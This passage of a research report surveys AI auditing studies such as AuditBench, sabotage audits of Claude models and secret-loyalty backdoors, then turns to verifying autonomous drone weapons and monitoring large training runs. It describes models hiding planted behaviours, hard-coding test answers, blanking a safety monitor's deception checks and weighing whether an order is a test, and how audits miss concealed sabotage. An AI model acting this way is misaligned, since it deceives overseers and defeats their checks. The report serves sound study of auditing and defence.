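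The researchers planted each behaviour in two versions of the public model Llama 3.3 70B, using a different method for each. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on examples of the behaviour, using 3,000 conversations meant to show it and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on descriptions of the behaviour, using 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, which had supposedly shown the behaviour in tests. During the audit, they told the model it was PRISM-4.

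*AuditBench* reports that the transcript-trained models confessed to their hidden behaviour in response to about 9 per cent of test prompts, and the document-trained models in response to about 51 per cent. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour. The milder method was supervised fine-tuning on answers from which an AI editor had removed any confession. The stronger method, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1 and 2 per cent respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure gives 56 models.

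### One investigation from start to finish

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can give the test model standing instructions and hold long conversations with it. In most experiments, the investigator also has one extra tool. It logs its observations and keeps a list of suspected behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to ten predictions. The investigation succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour.

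One of the harder target models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An agent that only chats with this model rarely discovers the favouritism, because the agent has no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. The agent did much better with a tool called scaffolded user sampling. The tool uses a separate AI model to write up to 100 conversation openings, then has the target model write the *user's* next message in each one instead of a reply.

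The test model had learned not to reveal its favouritism when speaking as an assistant, but the users it invented resembled those in its training conversations, and several introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent noticed this and sent the model messages from supposed employees of different AI companies. The model gave the unusual praise only to those claiming to work at Anthropic, so the agent included the favouritism in its final predictions. Against the milder training, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

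### Success rates by tool

The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools. The table shows *AuditBench*'s overall success rates for some of these sets.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues many pieces of raw text, with no conversation format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes many users' messages | 53.2% |
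| Scaffolded prefilling | The model continues many answers whose first words another AI has written | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | The agent must write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | An automated tester supplies the results of prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to resemble those of honest answers | 22.3% |

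The 58 per cent success rate for text completion is an average across models with very different results. The rate on the document-trained models was 87 per cent after the milder training and 83 per cent after KTO, so the transcript-trained models must have averaged only about 31 per cent. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents may write a similar document when asked to continue some text, much as poisoned models leaked their triggers to Microsoft's scanner. Text completion would expose a developer's secret equally well only if the model had learned it in a similar way.

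Transcript-trained models that had undergone KTO were the hardest to audit. Success rates averaged 22.2 per cent across tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools helped the agent identify some behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users mentioned specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on the easiest version of the model. Sparse autoencoders raised the number to eight, because they revealed internal features related to AI governance. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to activations, the agent succeeded in 15.

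These percentages may overstate how useful an agent would be to a working auditor. A successful run can include nine wrong predictions, and the auditor would have to investigate all ten. AuditBench also contains no harmless models, so its scores do not measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour that isn't there. In AISI's game, human auditors at first made that mistake with all three harmless models.

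### Why good evidence may not help the agent

The researchers also tested the tools without an agent, by giving each tool's output to a language model and asking whether it pointed to the right behaviour. Several tools that did well in this test barely helped the agent. *AuditBench* calls this difference a "tool-to-agent gap".

In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it, though it is a useful tool. When agents could choose the first words of a model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools avoid much of this problem by generating dozens of varied inputs from a single request.

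Tools could also distract agents from a better line of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped with the model that defers to users even when they are wrong. Agents identified it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. For the animal-welfare model, the number fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering did more damage because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those faults.

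Agents could fail to interpret relevant evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder provided a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A human expert or a more capable agent might have made the connection, so the failure may partly reflect the choice of Claude Haiku 4.5 as investigator.

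Improving a tool can also change its ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version of honesty steering found the hidden behaviour in AuditBench's document-trained models about 83 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original. But text completion already did about as well on these models, so the transcript-trained models would be a better test.

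### The trial with three open saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it carries out before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of the company. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The other two were harmless. An automated agent based on Petri used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

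He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. Guessing would get all five right only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But he had an easier task than AuditBench's agents, because he knew he was looking for sabotage.

One incriminating transcript began with a request to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The saboteur made the functions that looked for deception and self-preservation return empty lists, so the monitor would have stopped crashing but would no longer have detected either behaviour.

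The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 10 out of 10 for suspicion, while the rest average 3, the overall average is still only about 3.07. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself, including those the agent had marked as bizarre.

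The harmless models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs also sabotaged some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic's work, which gave the agent more chances to catch them.

### Models that try to avoid discovery

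The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and some of the saboteurs wrote down what they were doing. In one transcript, a supposed employee ordered a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur refused, which on its own would have looked to an auditor like following the rules. But its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the order was a test, in which case refusing might earn it more freedom to do damage later.

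A saboteur could also make only small errors that look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then be incriminating, and the auditor would have to notice that the model did worse on Anthropic's work than on similar work elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents make this kind of comparison well. A model that could recognise an audit might avoid sabotage until it was deployed.

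Passing an audit is therefore much stronger evidence against open sabotage than against concealed sabotage, just as clean test results are better evidence against random faults than against backdoors. The trial can't be used to estimate how often an audit would catch a concealed saboteur.

AuditBench comes closer to the concealed case because its models deny their hidden behaviour. But they do not change that behaviour when someone is watching, so they are still easier to catch than a model that deliberately evades an audit.

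### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model intensively on a single subject, which can leave unusually clear traces inside it. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues examined this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), using 61 small models and three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

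How the models had learned the habit greatly affected how easily tools that read their internals could find it. Activation oracles identified it 41 per cent of the time on average in one group of models, but 16 per cent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The most realistic method mixed the habit into the data of a normal training stage, and the oracles then identified it only about 11 per cent of the time. These models have about a billion parameters each, so the percentages may not apply to large ones. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt a tool that researchers have tried on only one kind of test model.

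Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the submarine, cake and Italian-food models with the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words. The method worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Careless training had damaged other models, and their habits were harder to read. An auditor therefore cannot correct AuditBench's scores just by assuming that natural behaviours are a fixed amount harder to find.

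A mistake in AuditBench's KTO data taught some models to continue past their answer and write the user's next message. The researchers found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who correctly reported the fault would have received no credit.

### Newer methods

An auditor might get a model to describe what it has learned, instead of investigating from outside. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours from the same original model. They then trained one small add-on, the adapter, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when the adapter was attached. The adapter also worked on models with behaviours that were not in its training data.

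An agent with this adapter succeeded on 59 per cent of AuditBench runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the same comparison. The advantage may be smaller, because text completion scores 58 per cent in AuditBench's corrected results. With the adapter, a copy of the model from the March 2025 audit revealed 16 of 52 reward-model biases, compared with two without it. The adapter never drew out the central objective of pleasing the reward model, which the human teams had found.

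Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a suspected behaviour. They train the model on blatant examples of it but allow only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less change than a model that doesn't. They measure this with the ratio

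*R* = (score after training a share of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

An *R* near 1 means the limited training brought out almost as much of the behaviour as full training. Shares between 3 and 25 per cent worked best. If the share is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but only in response to unusual prompts. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. This is encouraging evidence that the method does not depend on traces of artificial training.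 However, the auditor still has to suggest the behaviour, and the researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### From unwanted habits to offensive functions

Most of AuditBench's 14 behaviours concern how a model talks or what opinions it expresses, and none is a weapon. The agent reliably found flattery by chatting with the model, because flattery appeared in ordinary answers. Inserting a security hole into one company's software would be more like favouring Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that chatting rarely revealed. It might be even harder to find, since each answer could look like competent work and an agent would need to recognise the flaw in the code.

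Some later experiments tested behaviour closer to an offensive function. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on nine models that refused ordinary harmful requests but complied when the user wrote them in a secret code. The adapter helped to identify the missing refusals at least once in seven of the nine models, and in about 58 per cent of all attempts. It did not reveal that the requests had to be in code, so an auditor would have learned that someone had tampered with the model, but not how to reproduce the behaviour. The adapter also works only on models derived from the one it was trained for, and the auditor needs access to their weights.

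In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) got much worse results with black-box methods. They trained models to encourage serious harm on behalf of one political figure in narrow circumstances, and to behave normally otherwise. Questioning, prefilling and Petri did not reliably separate these models from ordinary ones unless the auditor already knew whom the model served, and even then detection was rare. Knowing the circumstances that activated the behaviour was not enough. The models were fairly small, but their behaviour was both dangerous and selective, unlike most of the behaviours in AuditBench.

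An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better. It found harmful examples even when they made up a small share of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. Training data was also very important to the successful teams in the March 2025 audit. Such a monitor would help most when an outsider had poisoned a developer's data without the developer's knowledge. A developer that had planted the function itself could remove the harmful examples before showing the data to an auditor.

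## Weapons whose autonomy is a software setting

Unlike AuditBench's investigators, who had to discover what a model was hiding, an inspector of armed drones knows what to look for. The inspector may still be unable to determine whether a drone can choose a target and attack it without a person's approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered a treaty that bans autonomous attacks but allows weapons that find and track targets and then wait for a human "go" signal. Under such a treaty, they wrote, "conversion to full lethal autonomy could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A state could declare that people control all its drones while secretly preparing the autonomous option. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no such option.

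### How a small change removes the operator

A drone that waits for approval already does most of the work of an autonomous one. Its computer picks out possible targets from the camera images, the operator confirms one, and the computer steers the drone towards it. In simplified form, the software might follow this rule:

attack if the computer recognises a target and the operator has confirmed it.

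An engineer could change the rule to:

attack if the computer recognises a target, and either the operator has confirmed it or the radio link is down.

Changing the software setting would leave the drone's camera, computer, radio and warhead the same. An inspector who watched the drone with its radio link working would see it wait for approval every time, because it would act without approval only after losing the link, much as a backdoor activates only when its trigger appears.

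Many Ukrainian drones can already continue an attack after losing contact with their operator. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes a "target lock" function. The operator marks a target, and the drone keeps following it even if Russian jamming cuts the connection. A person still chooses the target, and an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Business Insider that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep people involved.

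In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a small drone found several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not intervene.

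Rewriting the rule may take minutes, but the result could be a poor weapon, because the operator also catches the computer's mistakes. An army would therefore want to test the drone thoroughly before using it without an operator.

### The HX-2: claims and confirmed use

The HX-2, from the German company Helsing, is a drone that flies into its target and explodes. Helsing's product page, *HX-2*, gives it a range of up to 100 kilometres and claims that it can search for and engage targets without a data connection. The page also says that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. With an operator in the loop, the drone attacks only targets the operator has selected, while with an operator on the loop, it selects its own targets and the operator can override it unless jamming has cut the link. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and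 the UK* says that Helsing could technically let the AI decide whether to attack, but leaves that decision to people for ethical reasons.

Accounts from the front describe a less capable drone than Helsing does. Trud's *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing* relays a Bloomberg report on an internal German defence ministry presentation, which said that the HX-2 had trouble taking off in Ukrainian tests and lacked some of its planned AI components. In ABP Live's *German-Made AI Drones Deployed On Ukraine Front Line, Troops Flag Technical Issues*, a Ukrainian commander later told the German broadcaster DW that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself and flies on alone once the pilot has confirmed one, but cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. He also called it vulnerable to electronic warfare, although Helsing's page describes it as immune. Fakti.bg's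 *German drones for Ukraine* adds that the drone at first failed to take off during DW's visit, but hit a Russian truck on a later flight.

Helsing replied that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. In October, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that demand had since risen among Ukrainian units. In November, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reported that two German attack drones, from Helsing and its rival Stark, had passed live-fire trials.

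None of these accounts describes an HX-2 attacking a target without a person confirming it first. Autonomous attack is at most a reserve capability of this drone. Helsing can send it new software over the air, but outsiders do not know whether removing the confirmation step would mean changing a setting or doing months of work.

### Records that a state cannot quietly rewrite

Gubrud and Altmann proposed that inspectors check attacks that have already happened, instead of trying to prove what a weapon's software could do. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sets out an updated version of the scheme:

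1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. The system computes a hash of each record and stores it with the time in a "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone.
3. The control station sends its hash and time to the weapon's glass box. Their presence there shows that the two were in contact.
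4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of selected attacks, hashes them again and compares the results.

Suppose the control station logs an attack command at 14:03:07 and the weapon logs a shot at 14:03:09. These times are consistent with human control. If the weapon had fired at 14:03:05, the command could not have caused the shot.

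As with Anthropic's hashes of its vulnerability reports, a match proves that nobody has altered the record since it was hashed, but not that the list of records is complete. The glass box on the weapon partly solves this problem because it can detect shots on its own, which would reveal any shot with no matching command. This works only if the state has registered the weapon and left the device intact.

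Inspectors would need a register of every remotely operated weapon, glass boxes at both ends and regular access to them, but they would not need to see the control software. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record attacks by such weapons.

Software updates also undermine the scheme less than they would a code inspection, because every version has to produce records. But an update could let the computer choose a target and have the control station issue the matching command automatically. The video of the operator's hands should make this harder, unless the state stages it, which checking the hash would not detect. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

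Even a genuine record may not settle what the operator decided. Gubrud and Altmann point out that US policy requires an operator to "select" targets but doesn't specify whether this means moving a cursor over each one or just saying "Go". They suggest that a treaty could require one deliberate action to select an ambiguous target and another to start the attack.

One-way drones like the HX-2 are harder to monitor because they destroy their own "glass boxes", the onboard recorders, on impact. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before impact, but this requires a working link. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot confirms a truck as the target, the record ends there and would be the same whether the drone hit the truck or switched to a bus. A treaty could require drones to abandon an attack when they lose contact, but armies that rely on target lock would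 probably refuse.

The treaty organisation could check a random sample of attacks rather than all of them. If 100 of a state's 10,000 attacks in a year had been autonomous, a sample of 300 would have a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one of them. With only ten autonomous attacks, the probability would fall to about 26 per cent. Altmann would also let the organisation select suspicious events, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

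### Examining the wreckage

Investigators can examine a drone forensically without cooperation from the state that launched it. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that they collect downed drones, identify their parts, extract flight logs and images, and reverse-engineer the software. They would then compare the results with sensor data from the attack, intercepted orders and the state's published policies.

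Most individual clues have an innocent explanation.

| Clue | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | The drone attacked without an operator | It flew to coordinates that a person had programmed |
| A specialised AI chip | It can recognise or track objects | A person still chose the target |
| No AI chip | It probably cannot select targets | An ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone |
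| Hundreds of drones at once | There were too many for individual operators | They followed programmed routes |

Investigators in Ukraine had better evidence after a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, reports that wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Nvidia computers but no radio antennas. Because the computer was not encrypted, Ukrainian officials could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack. They concluded that people sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks, although the drone hit a wall instead.

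The code is much stronger evidence than the chip or the missing antenna. But the officials who read it work for one side in the war, and other states would find an independent laboratory more persuasive if it had a documented record of who had handled the wreckage. The finding also doesn't settle whether the attack was legally under human control. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe describes the same attack as "partial autonomy" because people had picked the general area, and states that want a narrow ban could argue that picking the area was enough control.

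Without such code, a dispute can last for years. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do so.

Wreckage is good evidence of how a drone worked on the day it crashed, because later updates cannot change its software, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the fleet. The manufacturer can also encrypt the next version or add a self-destruct function. A drone like the HX-2 uses a radio and onboard AI whether or not a person confirms the target, so investigators would have to recover a confirmation log to tell whether someone did.

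### Opening only the part that fires

A state that refuses to show inspectors all of a weapon's software might agree to show them a small part. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes dividing a weapon into two kinds of zone. Inspectors may examine the code and hardware in a *verification zone*, which would include the subsystem that releases the weapons. They may not look into a *quarantine zone*, such as the operating system, and they must assume that it contains AI.

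The inspector then traces every command that can reach the weapons. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, an AI might be sending it, and the drone fails the inspection. The drone passes if commands can come only from a human source through parts that the inspector has examined. The designers can separate the zones by leaving out any physical connection between them or by adding a *checkpoint*, software that accepts some commands and blocks others. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not an order to fire.

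Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a quick first check. This would do little to distinguish autonomous drones from those that are legally allowed to track targets, since both could need the same chips.

The inspection would reveal much less than a review of all the code, but it would require more access than Altmann's scheme. States would have to agree on where the zones begin and end, and probably redesign their weapons. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide easily.

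### One inspection, and what it leaves open

In a hypothetical inspection, an inspector opens the weapons bay of a drone that carries two small missiles and finds that the firing circuit's only input comes from a checkpoint board. The board is connected to the radio and the targeting computer by separate lines. The inspector reads the board's code, which accepts an order to fire only if it carries the operator's digital signature. The targeting computer may send only coordinates.

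The inspector then tests the board. An order to fire from the targeting computer has no effect, while a signed order from the control station closes the circuit. Before leaving, the inspector hashes the board's code and keeps the hash. The inspection establishes that the targeting computer on this drone could not command the firing circuit during the visit.

The inspector still can't be sure of the following:

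- The code may change. Technicians could load a new version that evening and restore the approved one before the next visit.
- A person may not be sending the signed orders. The inspector traced them to a radio link, and a computer at the control station could hold the operator's key.
- The operator may not be making a real decision. Someone who approves every suggestion within a second adds little human judgement.
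- The missile may go somewhere else. If the targeting computer can change the coordinates after the operator has approved a target, the order to fire will still be valid.
- Other drones of the same model may have different wiring, or the state may have drones that it never declared.

Verification zones also suit some weapons better than others. A one-way drone attacks by flying into its target, so its steering matters as much as its detonation circuit. If the operator arms the warhead at launch, a targeting computer with no access to the detonator could still select the target. For a weapon like the HX-2, the zone would probably have to include the steering, which the maker would be less willing to open to inspection.

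Mittelsteadt proposes ways to detect changes between inspections. A small device on the drone could periodically hash the code and send the result to inspectors. But harmless fixes change the hash just as forbidden modifications do, and Helsing advertises frequent updates to deal with new threats, so hashing the whole system would produce many false alarms. Hashing only the checkpoint would be more practical, because its code should rarely need to change.

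Another device could monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that a running computer gives off. The inspector would record the normal patterns and return if an unfamiliar one appeared. Mittelsteadt cites research in which a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that it works on a combat drone, where worn circuits and nearby jamming could change the patterns too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting chips that verify their own use, but warns that a state could stop the verification at any moment.

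### Whether imperfect checks are enough

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as Altmann quotes it, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical solutions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that military AI has no physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept, like the one used to verify a 1987 nuclear treaty. Inspectors under that treaty distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off.

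Biological weapons may be a closer parallel. Fujimoto and Benz argue that states failed to agree on formal verification for the Biological Weapons Convention because so many governments and companies were involved, research skills had spread worldwide, and most of the technology had civilian uses. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI, because software is intangible and changes quickly. Critics of arms control also worry that inspections could reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

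Supporters of partial checks set a lower standard. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought verification effective if it detected any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit. Mittelsteadt adds that checks can discourage cheating even when they fall short of this, because a state that can't be sure of escaping detection has a reason to comply. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly observe bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although those agreements have no compliance measures. Autonomous attack would give an army a larger advantage than either weapon, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

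The disagreement depends largely on which violation a state fears. Suppose a country switches 5,000 drones to autonomous attack on the first night of a war. Altmann's organisation might not request the records for months, possibly a year, long after the attack had succeeded. After-the-fact checks fail Nitze's test in this case. They would do better in a long war, where a state that routinely used autonomous attacks would leave more suspicious records and wreckage every week. Verification zones could help against a surprise attack if switching to autonomous attack required a visible change to every drone's hardware.

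Gubrud and Altmann were also optimistic because they expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. The war in Ukraine weakens this argument. According to DroneXL, Russia began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026 and tested the system in attacks on a city. Permitted flights with target lock can also produce much of the data that engineers need to improve target recognition.

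A ban on all armed drones would be far easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and guns. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Imperfect checks are the only realistic alternative to none, and they would be worth having as long as governments did not rely on them to rule out a surprise attack.

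Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing better arms-control methods. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies now drive AI development, so much of the relevant knowledge is outside the arms-control profession. They want researchers to help define forbidden capabilities precisely enough to measure, and to design ways for states to share weights, code, training data or logs without revealing secrets. They also propose tamper-resistant safeguards and research into whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks of military AI.

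Fujimoto and Benz's case is convincing for weapons that learn to recognise targets, since arms-control experts will need help judging what such a system might attack. Building a reliable checkpoint or glass box is mainly a job for security engineers. Many of their examples concern language models that advise military commanders, and their proposals would need much more detail before an inspector could apply them to a drone.

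### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from a text that government experts had been drafting. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia had pushed for late changes to the text, including to a section on human judgement and control.

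The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* states that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the Brazilian ambassador as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy"; Brazil and six other countries had proposed treaty negotiations.

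The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call for negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed that call in a General Assembly committee.

States that want to demonstrate human control can act before the experts finish. Altmann suggests that they could start keeping secure engagement records voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. This would test the glass boxes in practice and preserve evidence that could not be recovered under a later treaty.

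## Monitoring large training runs between rival states

Outsiders can't see a software change inside a drone, but they can easily spot a large data centre. A state that wants a powerful new model for attacks has to train it first, and training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors check it. Any undeclared run above that threshold would violate the agreement.

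Each government would require its AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask to visit a site when the figures did not match. The arrangement would only give each country warning of what the other was building, and neither would have to stop or limit its training.

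Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, does not claim that the two governments want such an agreement. He assumes that both expect to keep developing AI and that neither can be sure a temporary lead would last. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have good reason to hide its progress.

### How much computation a large run takes

Consider a cluster of 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations (simple sums such as additions and multiplications) per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of this speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster performs

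10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

If the agreement set its threshold at 10^25, the cluster would pass it after about 29 days, leaving the monitors two months to ask questions before the model was finished. Daley stresses this timing because a violation discovered only after someone has trained and copied the model gives the other side no chance to respond.

A state could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the run across sites. Four sites with 2,500 chips each would perform about 7.8 × 10^24 operations per site, so the threshold would have to apply to the total for the same model across all sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, monitors would have to cover small data centres as well as large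 ones.

The threshold would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, training the same model would take 7.8 × 10^24 operations after two years, and the model would no longer need to be declared. The two states could lower the threshold, but this would bring more ordinary research under monitoring. Daley adds that some models become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question, which requires no new training run.

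### Two properties that shape arms control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, on whose work Daley draws, describe two properties of a technology that affect whether rivals can monitor it. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

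A state needs closer monitoring to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also in wide use, closer monitoring exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expected agreements to be hardest when both conditions held. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, which gave 29 cases because some of the technologies changed over time.

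| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreement was often possible with intrusive inspections or narrow bans. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

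The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as its missile forces. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger, visibly different rockets into space. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first missile limits.

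In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from possible weapons fairly well. By the late 1970s this was harder, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and companies had also come to rely on satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

These histories support the theory but don't prove it. Relations between the superpowers also changed in those years, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies. The worst group contains only five cases. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other factors affect whether states agree, and claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder.

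They expect military AI to fall into the worst group, and suggest that states might do better to regulate its use than its possession. Monitors could then look for the effects of forbidden actions, but only after the harm had occurred. Daley's agreement aims to give earlier warning by monitoring chips.

### Missile silos, fermenters and training clusters

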